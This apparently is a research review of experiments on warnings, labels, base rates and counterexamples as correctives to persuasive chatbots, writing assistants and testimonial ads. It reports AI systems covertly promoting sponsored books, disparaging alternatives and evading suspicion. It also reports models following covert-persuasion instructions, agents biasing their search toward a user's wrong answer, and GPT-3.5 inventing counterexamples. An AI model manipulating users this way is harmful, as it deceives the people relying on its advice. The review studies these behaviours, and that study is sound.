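The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they may have had a real effect. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. If the chatbot's influence is the increase above that level, the warning and labels removed about 14 percent of it, and only about 37 percent even at the favourable end of the interval. The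 comparison is also weakened because Salvi and colleagues tested the two versions in separate studies, without the warning and labels in January and with them in February.

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 percent of those who saw the strong promotion without a notice reported any bias. The survey asked whether the assistant seemed biased, and someone could see a "Sponsored" label without considering the recommendations biased. The score of 35.1 percent with labels therefore does not mean that two-thirds of participants missed the labels.

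Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, once before and once after an explanation of the experiment's full purpose. Among those who had seen the labels, 38.7 percent kept the book at first, and that share fell by 5 percentage points after the explanation. The share fell by about as much among people who had received no notice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have made some people less willing to keep their book. Most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

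The labels may have done so little because the chatbots played down the other books as well as praising the sponsored one. They raised doubts about the alternatives and described them flatly, and these two tactics had the strongest statistical links with choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not assign them at random. A "Sponsored" label gives readers a reason to discount the praise for one book, but it doesn't reveal that the other four descriptions are slanted too, or supply the missing reasons to read those books. In the labelled version, some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, an example of an adviser exploiting a disclosure.

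Hiding the promotion reduced the chatbot's influence more than disclosing it did. When instructed to avoid suspicion, the chatbot wrote descriptions of more similar length and criticised the alternatives less. This cut selection of sponsored books by 20.5 points, over three times the reduction with the warning and labels.

People may also overlook an advertising disclosure. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 60 people used chatbots that put advertisements in their answers, with a disclosure modelled on Google's sponsored search results. Twenty-seven noticed the disclosure, another four clicked on it, and 29 did neither.

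### Warnings on writing assistants

Warnings failed more clearly when an AI helped people write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. People wrote short essays on public issues while an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers set the assistant to favour one side.

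In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, as another group did, had less effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, felon voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after their opinions had been measured. Some were told of the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others right after. Neither notice reduced the shift in opinions. Most people who saw biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

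Dolan describes the warning as a notice of bias, while Scientific American describes it as a warning about possible misinformation. The difference matters because someone watching for falsehoods may check each suggestion, find it true, and overlook that every suggestion supports the same side.

Writing with an assistant may also change where people's ideas come from. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. The writers had shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and developing the assistant's suggestions. A warning might help them reject a suggestion, but it would not bring to mind arguments they never looked for. Williams-Ceci offers other possible explanations, including that people adjust their opinions to match what they have written.

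Explaining the bias later is also untested as a remedy for longer-term effects. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an earlier study of a similar assistant, the researchers debriefed participants for ethical reasons and asked for comments. The debriefing was completed by 1,469 participants, typically in under two minutes, but the researchers did not present it as a test of whether opinions returned to where they had started.

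### Why did some notices work and others fail?

The notices differed in how much they revealed about the selection procedure.

| Notice | What people learned | What they had to work out | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The speaker is a machine | Whether it has a goal, and which | None of any size |
| Intent disclosure (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The goal, the method and the instructions | Which facts it left out | Cut by about half |
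| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Chatbots may persuade and select | Whether this one does, and in which direction | Cut by about half |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | The chatbot promotes the marked books | How it plays down the others | Cut by about 14 percent, not significant |
| Warning about a writing assistant (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | The suggestions may be biased | Which arguments are missing | None detected |

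How much a label reveals can't fully explain this pattern. The general warning gave much less detail than the intent disclosure but worked about as well. The shoppers knew which books the chatbot was promoting, and most still chose one.

Political opinions may be easier to defend than choices between unfamiliar products. Someone who has opposed a policy for years can recall reasons to resist a chatbot's arguments for it. A reader comparing five unfamiliar novels knows little except what the chatbot has written about them. Choosing the wrong novel also does little harm, so the reader has less reason to check. But warnings failed in the writing experiments, which also covered political subjects, so the subject cannot be the whole explanation.

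It may matter more whether people are responding to someone else's argument or making their own. In a conversation, the chatbot's argument stays separate from the user's, and the user can dispute it, but a writing assistant's suggestions appear while the user is still deciding what to say.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. The other results give this only limited support. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though it came before the conversation, while the "Sponsored" labels had little effect even though they appeared beside the books.

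Some of the difference may come from how researchers measured influence, because a choice is a cruder measure than a rating. A shopper could discount the chatbot's praise a lot and still prefer the book it promoted. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to people judging policies and people choosing books, then asking both groups for ratings and a final choice.

### Less influence is not always more accuracy

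A notice can also weaken influence that people would benefit from accepting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

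Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, a 28 percent smaller correction. If the economists are right, the warning left people less accurate than they would have been without it.

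The wording of a notice can matter even when the facts are identical. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people making medical decisions either an AI's rate of accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to stop people following wrong suggestions. The two versions are equivalent, so a reader following Bayes' theorem would respond to both in the same way.

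Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Salvi and colleagues had a benchmark for the correct response, so their studies don't show whether the influence that remained after disclosure was warranted. In the policy experiment, an automated check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's factual claims as accurate. The disclosure therefore reduced the influence of a mostly true but one-sided case, and a shift of 6.3 points could be too large, too small or about right. In the book experiment, sponsorship was assigned at random, so the promoted books were no better on average than the others. But a participant who knew a lot about one book and little about the rest might still have had reason to choose it.

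### What laws and developers require

The EU AI Act requires the AI label that made no difference in the policy experiment. Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also covers deepfakes and the marking of AI-generated content, but it does not require a chatbot to disclose what it has been told to make people believe. The experiment tested only live conversations, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, and labels may be more useful in social media feeds, where the source is less clear.

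Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic of the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they suggest its approach as a model. They also want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because otherwise a campaign could misstate its chatbot's purpose.

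Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own rules about persuasion, which they revise from time to time. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. It does not count persuasive writing or arguing a side as lying, because these are not the model's sincere claims. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omission. It allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, but not content designed to manipulate particular people or groups.

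These rules allow one-sided material that somebody has requested. The person who asks for a persuasive essay knows it is one-sided, but later readers may not. A campaign's chatbot raises a similar problem, because the campaign requested the persuasion, not the user.

Models usually followed instructions to persuade covertly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra declined the role at the start of only five of the 1,500 policy conversations. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, in their instructions for covert promotion, they told the models that participants had agreed to take part in a study involving deception.

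## Do typical figures shown beside selected examples correct the impression?

A typical figure partly corrects the impression, and does so much better than a warning that the examples are unusual. Readers told that "the average dieter lost 4 kilograms" don't have to guess the typical result, as they do when told only that "these dieters did unusually well." Taha (2015) points out in *Selling the Outlier* that people can know an advertiser picked its best customers without knowing how much weight a typical customer loses.

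### Testimonials and the 10-pound notice

The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. Its 1980 guidelines let an advertiser whose testimonial described unusually good results either disclose what customers generally achieve or warn that the testimonial had limited relevance to others. The FTC commissioned two studies of how well such notices work.

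Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, tested warnings on 200 users of dietary supplements, most of them aged 60 or over. Among people who saw only a letter praising a supplement, 12 percent thought it would relieve pain in at least half of those who tried it. A booklet of 18 testimonials raised that share to 79 percent. With a boxed notice on every page stating that the testimonials proved nothing and that readers "should not expect to have similar results", the share was 68 percent. None of the four notices made a significant difference, although with about 35 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate one. Only one of the 132 people who saw a notice mentioned it when describing the booklet's message.

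The larger study, Hastak and Mazis's *Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity* (2004), included a typical figure. Interviewers questioned 1,624 people in shopping malls, 582 of them about a fictional weight-loss program called WeightGuard. The five customers in the ad had lost 24 to 36 pounds in one version and 48 to 72 in another. Some ads had no notice, and others had one of three notices in bold red type. After taking the ad away, interviewers asked how much weight it suggested new users would lose in three months, and how much the respondents themselves expected new users to lose on average.

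| Notice | 24–36 pound ad: thought it suggested at least 24 pounds | 24–36 pound ad: expected at least 20 pounds | 48–72 pound ad: thought it suggested at least 48 pounds | 48–72 pound ad: expected at least 20 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 67% | 69% | 87% |
| "Results not typical" | 75% | 66% | 55% | 83% |
| Experiences of a few people, similar results unlikely | 76% | 64% | 48% | 81% |
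| Average user loses about 10 pounds in three months | 38% | 46% | 15% | 42% |

Anyone who believed the last notice should have expected about 10 pounds, because the question was about the same average over the same three months. The figure reduced the share expecting 20 pounds or more by about a third with the milder ad and by about half with the more extreme one. Neither warning reduced that share by more than 7 percent.

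Missing the notice can explain at most part of why so many people still expected at least twice the stated average. With the more extreme ad, 27 percent thought the ad suggested a loss of 20 pounds or more, but 42 percent expected a loss that large, so some people took in the lower figure and still expected more. Taha attributes this to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if they know they should ignore it.

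Optimism may be another reason. Hastak and Mazis also tested an ad in which customers praised WeightGuard without giving numbers, and half the people who saw it expected a loss of at least 20 pounds. The typical figure therefore lowered expectations to roughly what they were with testimonials that gave no numbers. No group saw the 10-pound figure without testimonials, so the study can't separate the effect of the testimonials from what people would have hoped for anyway. It also tested the figure on only 127 people and one product.

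### What US advertisers must now disclose

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) ended protection for ads that carried only a warning. Advertisers objected that two studies of print ads could not justify a policy for all media, and that many companies, especially new ones, could not find out what their customers typically achieved. They also submitted a survey in which most consumers expected their results to differ from those in testimonials. The FTC replied that the survey had asked about testimonials in general without showing people any. Even so, 31 percent of those asked about weight-loss programs expected to do at least as well as the person giving the testimonial.

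The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, and they still let an advertiser use a warning if it has reliable tests showing that the whole ad doesn't mislead people. The FTC doubts that many ads would pass such tests. After a settlement with the diet company Medifast, the FTC's *Life in the (Medi)fast lane* (2012) told marketers that disclaimers like "results will vary" "aren't likely to disclaim anything".

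The current version, the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), keeps the 2009 approach. If an advertiser can't show that a testimonial is representative, it should clearly disclose the "generally expected performance in the depicted circumstances" and have evidence for that figure. In one example, three homeowners saved $100 to $150 a month with a new heat pump, but fewer than one buyer in five saves that much. "Results not typical" would not be enough, but "the average homeowner saves $35 per month" could be. The disclosure must also change the overall impression the ad gives. In the FTC's own study, even a prominent and accurate average left more than 40 percent of people expecting far too much.

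### Warnings on investment ads

Ads for mutual funds, which pool investors' money, show a similar difference between warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US investment regulator, requires ads that show past returns to warn that these do not guarantee future ones. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested that warning on ads for funds that had beaten their competitors, asking participants how likely they were to invest and what returns they expected. Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, concluded that the required warning fails to reduce investors' focus on past returns.

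The researchers also tested a warning that funds that have outperformed their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future". According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010), it worked better but did not fully dissuade the students in the study. The researchers acknowledged that people flicking through a magazine would probably pay less attention to it than the students did.

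The stronger warning contains no number, but it tells investors what usually happens. The standard warning is compatible with almost any forecast, since a fund can be very likely to do well without being guaranteed to. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports from seven experiments that investors understood the standard disclosure but still believed that past trends would continue. Compatibility with what people already believe may also help explain why disclaimers in general have a poor record. *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed 18 experiments, and disclaimers were ineffective or harmful in all 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

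### When one story outweighs the figure

Communication researchers use the term "exemplification" for the influence of individual cases in the news. A meta-analysis of 26 results from 5,480 people found that messages with such cases were more persuasive than messages with base rates or without cases (a modest average effect size of 0.26). Another found the largest effects on people's estimates of how common something is or what the public thinks, but these effects became less certain once the analysis accounted for related measurements from the same studies. The averages in these meta-analyses don't measure how well a base rate corrects the impression when readers see it beside a case.

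Medical experiments have tested this combination of figures and examples more directly. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3 percent of 1,000 patients. Some participants then read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued. The trial result already included Jamie, so the story should not have changed anyone's estimate. It still made people rate the injections as less effective, both in this experiment and in two further ones.

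A story about a patient who got better had no such effect when people also saw the trial result. Line and colleagues connect this with a general tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Because the success rate was already 87.3 percent, a success story may also have had little room to raise anyone's opinion. The finding therefore doesn't show that success stories are harmless when shown beside a low success rate, as in the WeightGuard ads.

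In the third experiment, with 1,539 people, some participants also saw a picture of 100 small figures, coloured to show how many patients the treatment would help. The picture raised their opinion of the treatment, but Jamie's story lowered opinions by about as much with the picture as without it. Line and colleagues circled one figure to make clear that Jamie was part of the trial, so a misunderstanding about where the story came from is unlikely to explain its effect.

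Other studies suggest that format can matter more than this. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* reviews an experiment by Fagerlin and colleagues on treatments for angina, a heart condition. Patients' stories swayed people's choices, but pictograms of the statistics helped counter this effect. In Winterbottom and colleagues' experiment on kidney dialysis, a summary table did not counter the effect of the stories. The two experiments covered different illnesses and information, so they can't prove that pictures work better than tables, but they are a reason to try a small picture.

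### A display for AI answers

An AI answer could give four facts beside its examples: how many cases the system found, how many it is showing and why, the rate in the whole set, and where that rate comes from. Here is how they might look beside the five diet stories, using invented numbers.

| Part of the display | Text beside the stories |
|---|---|
| Cases found | A clinic's records of 400 people who started this diet |
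| Cases shown | Five, all picked from the 60 known to have kept off at least 5 kilograms for a year |
| Rate in the whole set | Of the 300 people the clinic could trace, 60 succeeded and 240 did not (20 in 100) |
| Source of the rate | The clinic's own follow-up after one year. It could not trace the other 100 people |

The third row does the most to correct the impression, because it includes the failures. The other rows let the reader judge whether to trust the rate. If the display is too long for a phone screen, the system could put "About 20 in 100 people succeeded" above the stories and the rest below. The rate should probably come first, because shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave AI summaries more weight when they read them before individual reviews.

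All the studies above used ads or written and video materials, so the claim that the display would help chatbot users is a prediction. An easy test would show some people the rate alone and others the rate with five success stories. Both groups should reach the same estimate, because the rate already counts those five people, and any gap would measure how much the stories still mislead. Researchers could also borrow the design of *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), which varied how distorted the cases in an article on carjacking were and how precise its base rates were.

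### Whose rate is it?

The same records can yield several true rates, depending on which people the system counts. Philosophers and statisticians call the choice among them the reference-class problem. Suppose that 120 of the 400 people in the invented records followed the diet for the full year, and 54 of them succeeded. The success rate is 45 percent among people who kept to the diet and 20 percent among everyone the clinic traced. A reader deciding whether to start needs the lower figure, because they can't know in advance whether they will keep going.

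The FTC's current Guides contain almost the same case. An ad truthfully discloses that people who stay with a program for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start stay that long. The FTC considers this inadequate, because the figure doesn't tell people who join what to expect. Its other examples involve similar choices:

- Savings from heat pumps in a southern climate can mislead buyers in the north.
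- If a few people lose a great deal of weight, the mean may be 15 pounds while the median is 8, and the ad should not present 15 as the average.
- A statement that most women lose "between 10 and 50 pounds" covers too wide a range to be useful.

A narrower group doesn't always give a more useful rate, because it contains fewer people. Suppose a 64-year-old asks about the diet, and the records include 20 traced people over sixty, two of whom succeeded. Their 10 percent success rate seems more relevant than the overall 20 percent, but the true rate for older people could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent, compared with about 16 to 25 percent for all 300. A sensible answer would give the overall rate first, then the result for older people with the number of cases, and explain that 20 people are too few to show whether age makes a difference.

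A system can also mislead without stating anything false by choosing which group to report. A chatbot that tends to please its users could quote the 45 percent to someone keen on the diet and the 10 percent to someone who doubts it. Developers could prevent this by fixing the default group in advance, for example everyone who started, and having the system explain when it uses a different one.

### Missing and mistaken rates

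Often nobody has recorded the failures. Suppose the system searches the web instead of a clinic's records and finds 40 posts about the diet, 36 of them by people who succeeded. "36 of 40" describes only people who post, though it looks like a base rate. The same split would appear if the diet worked for only 20 percent of people and those who succeeded were 36 times as likely to write about it as those who failed. A count of search results should go in the first row of the display, never the third.

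When part of the record is missing, the system can give the lowest and highest possible figures. The clinic lost track of 100 people, so the diet worked for between 15 percent of those who started (if all 100 failed) and 40 percent (if all 100 succeeded). Though wide, this range still contradicts the impression that nearly everyone succeeds. When studies disagree, the system can give each result with its population and length of follow-up instead of averaging figures that measure different things.

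The FTC faced the same difficulty with companies that don't know their typical results. It lets them extrapolate from sound clinical studies of similar people, but not across large differences, such as from obese young men to older overweight women. A company with no suitable evidence can still use general praise, such as a customer's remark that a product was the best they had tried, as long as the ad doesn't imply a typical result. Similarly, a chatbot without a usable rate could show how people planned their meals and leave out how much weight they lost. Adding "we don't know how often this works" to five dramatic successes would be honest, but it would closely resemble the warnings that failed in the FTC's studies.

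Taha asks regulators to consider banning ads that show atypical results, because disclosures don't fully correct the impression the ads give and the testimonials contain little useful information. The second reason is weaker for AI answers, since someone who has already chosen a diet may learn a lot from how a night-shift worker stuck to it.

A wrong rate could do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the model copies the 45 percent from the wrong row of the clinic's table and presents it as the rate for everyone who started. Readers who rely on typical figures, as they should, will be wrong by more than a factor of two, and the careful display will make the mistake look well documented. It is safest to have ordinary software count the cases and insert the figure, and to have the model write only the words around it. If the rate comes from a published study, the system should link to the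 passage that contains it, and a separate check should confirm that the number, the group and the period all match. If the check fails, the system should leave out both the rate and the success stories.

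## Do counterexamples supplied by the AI help?

When nobody has recorded a trustworthy rate, an AI can still show readers cases that don't fit its examples. These counterexamples help people catch the AI's mistakes but also make them doubt its correct answers, so counterexamples improve accuracy mainly on questions the AI often gets wrong.

How much a counterexample matters depends on the claim. One person who finished a diet and regained the weight refutes the universal claim "Everyone who finishes this diet keeps the weight off," however the AI found that person. "Most people who finish this diet keep the weight off" is a statistical claim, which allows for some failures. Suppose the AI picks one person at random and finds a failure. That result is five times as likely if the diet fails half of those who finish it as if it fails one in ten, so a reader should think somewhat less of the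 diet. But if the AI searched hundreds of records to find a failure, it should barely change the reader's estimate, and the same is true of successes found that way.

### The procedure

Suppose an AI has shown five stories of people who went running while on the diet and felt well. It could supply counterexamples in five steps:

1. State the claim that the examples support, such as "Running on this diet is safe", and whether it concerns everyone or most people.
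2. Search for cases where the claim fails, using words that describe failure, such as "fainted while running".
3. Check each case against its source. It must be real, involve the same diet and contradict the claim.
4. Decide how many cases to show, and which ones.
5. Say how the system found them, for example "We searched 100 records for people who fainted and found five."

A search that finds no counterexamples is also worth reporting, along with how many cases it covered. If 3 percent of runners on the diet faint, about one in twenty random samples of 100 runners on the diet will include nobody who fainted.

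A user's stated opinion can bias an AI's search for evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models search short documents about fictional people and events. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna then retrieved evidence against that answer 55.5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in most trials but still gave the user's wrong answer in many of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

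An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 points for GLM-5. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, got more consistent gains on a puzzle where models had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Models often tested sets that fitted their current guess. Prompts to consider counterexamples raised the share of rules discovered from 42 to 56 percent among models that reason at length before answering. A developer should test such an instruction on its own model, and measure the accuracy of the final answers as well as how much opposing evidence the model finds.

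### Considering the opposite

Psychologists were trying a similar remedy on people in the 1980s. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found that a number experts had just seen influenced their estimates less if they first listed arguments against it.

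Those experts had to think of the arguments themselves. An AI that supplies counterexamples saves readers that effort, but readers may then think less about the counterexamples.

### When an AI argues both sides

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) sensibly proposed judging an argument against an AI's answer by whether it makes people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes without significantly reducing their accuracy. Three experiments show that this is hard to achieve.

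In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to check. Some read GPT-3.5's explanation of whether a claim was true, while others read its arguments for and against the claim without learning which side it favoured. Each group had only 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims.

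Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about it. The participants first questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side.

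| Experiment | Accuracy with both sides, compared with one | Confidence | Reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 56% against 35% when the AI was wrong, 73% against 87% when it was right | Lower in both groups than among people who read search results | People followed fewer wrong explanations, but also fewer right ones |
| Recchia and colleagues | 73% against 69%, no significant difference | Less accurate (Brier score 0.376 against 0.329) | The odds people gave the AI's answer rose about 2.9 times, against 5 times |
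| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% against 60.0% | More accurate (Brier score 0.231 against 0.335) | People with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions, against 22.9% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the single adviser was right more often in some experiments than in others. In the first experiment, reading both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the AI was right. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 40 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong on about 22 percent of the claims, so overall accuracy was about 69 percent for people who read both sides, compared with 74 percent for those who read one explanation.

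The COVID-19 experiment was designed so that the adviser was wrong about half the time. The reported figures imply that people reached the right answer in 84 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and in 37 percent when the adviser argued against it. At those rates, a single adviser would do as well as the debate if it was right about 70 percent of the time. This calculation ignores the possibility that people might trust a more reliable adviser more. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the AI's own answer was right three times out of four, which is above that 70 percent, and showing both sides brought no clear overall gain.

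Counterexamples may be more useful alongside hand-picked success stories than they were in these experiments. An AI that shows only successes gives a false impression when failures are common, even if it is accurate on other questions.

Another approach is to show opposing reasons only to people who trust the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with an AI's advice. Some saw one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, but only after rating their trust above 8 out of 10. In those high-trust cases, they accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 percent less often than people who saw no reasons, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 20 percent. Showing the reasons every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users were less accurate if they always saw reasons than if they never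 did.

A ten-second pause without any opposing reasons also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. A chatbot would also need an estimate of how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every question, and could not predict it well enough from behaviour alone.

It also matters whose answer the opposing evidence challenges. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than an alternative, such as the one the user was likely to make. These explanations give people reasons to doubt their own choice but not the AI's, and people relied on wrong advice about as much as they did with one-sided explanations.

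### One for, one against, and 95 to 5

The main difficulty is that someone has to select the counterexamples too. Suppose 100 people in a clinic's records went running while on the diet. Ninety-five felt well and five fainted, and one of those five spent two nights in hospital. The AI could choose cases from these records in at least three ways.

| Selection | Cases shown | Share who fainted, if the reader takes the display for a random sample | What a reader who knows the rule learns |
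|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One runner who felt well and one who fainted | 50% | Both outcomes happen |
| Proportional | 19 who felt well and one who fainted | 5% | The true share |
| Strongest available | The runner who went to hospital | 100% | Nobody in the records fared worse |

Equal selection can badly mislead readers, even though it looks fair. Two runners drawn at random from these records would include one who fainted and one who didn't only 9.6 percent of the time. If half of the runners had fainted, the chance would be 50.5 percent. A reader who thought the two rates of fainting equally likely, and assumed the pair was drawn at random, would become 84 percent sure that half of all runners faint. A reader who knew that the AI always shows one of each would learn nothing from the pair about which rate was right.

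Proportional selection gives the right impression only if the display holds enough examples. If 5 percent of cases are counterexamples, a display of five stories would include none after rounding. Even a random draw of 20 runners would miss all five who fainted about 32 percent of the time, so the AI has to set the proportions deliberately.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) discusses a proportional rule for choosing which political views an answer should include. In an answer with four sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population is represented. A group of 5 percent would be guaranteed a place only in an answer with at least 20 sides. This rule suits questions of value better than questions of fact, because how many people believe a claim doesn't determine whether it is true.

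Showing the strongest available case is best for explaining what can go wrong. A runner may reasonably want to know about the hospital stay even if such stays are rare. But the AI should say that it searched 100 records for the worst outcome, because a search of 10,000 records would probably find something worse even if running were no more dangerous.

Adding the totals helps, but may not fully correct the impression of an even split. Journalists call it "false balance" when equal treatment of unequal positions creates this impression. In several experiments, Koehler (2016, *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*) showed people exactly how many film critics or economists took each side of a question. Some people also read one comment from each side, and knew how the experimenter had picked the comments. Those who read the comments saw less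 agreement among the experts, and distinguished less clearly between questions on which experts largely agreed and questions that divided them. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

Koehler suggests several possible reasons, including that people may fail to discount a comment even when they know that someone chose it because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make the question seem two-sided, which pulls people's estimates towards the middle. The experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, so they don't show how a pair of cases would affect estimates of how often runners faint. They are still a good reason not to pair the runners. If the user asks how common fainting is, "5 of the 100 runners in these records fainted" is enough.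 If the user asks what could happen, the AI can add the hospital case below that figure.

### What can go wrong in practice

A model that has to produce a counterexample may invent one. In Si and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 had to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It cited proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft had visited, and wrote that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. Newer models make fewer such elementary mistakes, but when they are told to find a counterexample, there still may not be one to find. The system should be able to report that it found none, and ordinary software should check that every case the system shows matches a real record.

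A weak counterexample can make the claim look stronger than it is. If the AI mentions only a runner who felt a little tired, a reader who assumes this was the worst case in the records will conclude that running on the diet is very safe, even though five people fainted. Readers do judge arguments this way. In Si and colleagues' study, after people read both sides, about 42 percent of their explanations for their judgments were that one side was more convincing. If the AI shows a mild case, it should also say that worse ones exist.

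Weighing evidence also takes time. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation from the AI took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who just got a recommendation, and were no more accurate. But they demanded about as much evidence before accepting a theme as people working without AI, while those who got recommendations accepted themes more readily.

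Many users will skip opposing evidence if they have to ask for it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that showing people evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation, improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance, though people also rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a version that showed such evidence only on request. People made little use of it, and their decisions didn't significantly improve.

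Putting the evidence closer to the answer seems to help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people checked claims with the evidence one click away in the same window, and they named that evidence as their most useful information more often than anything else. A counterexample that could change the user's decision should therefore appear in the answer itself, with only the supporting records behind a link.

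## Should an AI show representative samples by default, or curate and say so?

Counterexamples correct a one-sided selection after the AI has made it, but an AI could also avoid the problem by drawing its cases at random. Random sampling is the better policy when users want to know whether something is true or how often it happens, but well-chosen examples are better when they want to learn how to do something. Nobody seems to have tested the two policies against each other with chatbot users, so much of the evidence is indirect.

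### Examples that follow the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that produces examples to fit what the user already believes. They prove that such examples make individual users more confident but leave average beliefs unchanged.

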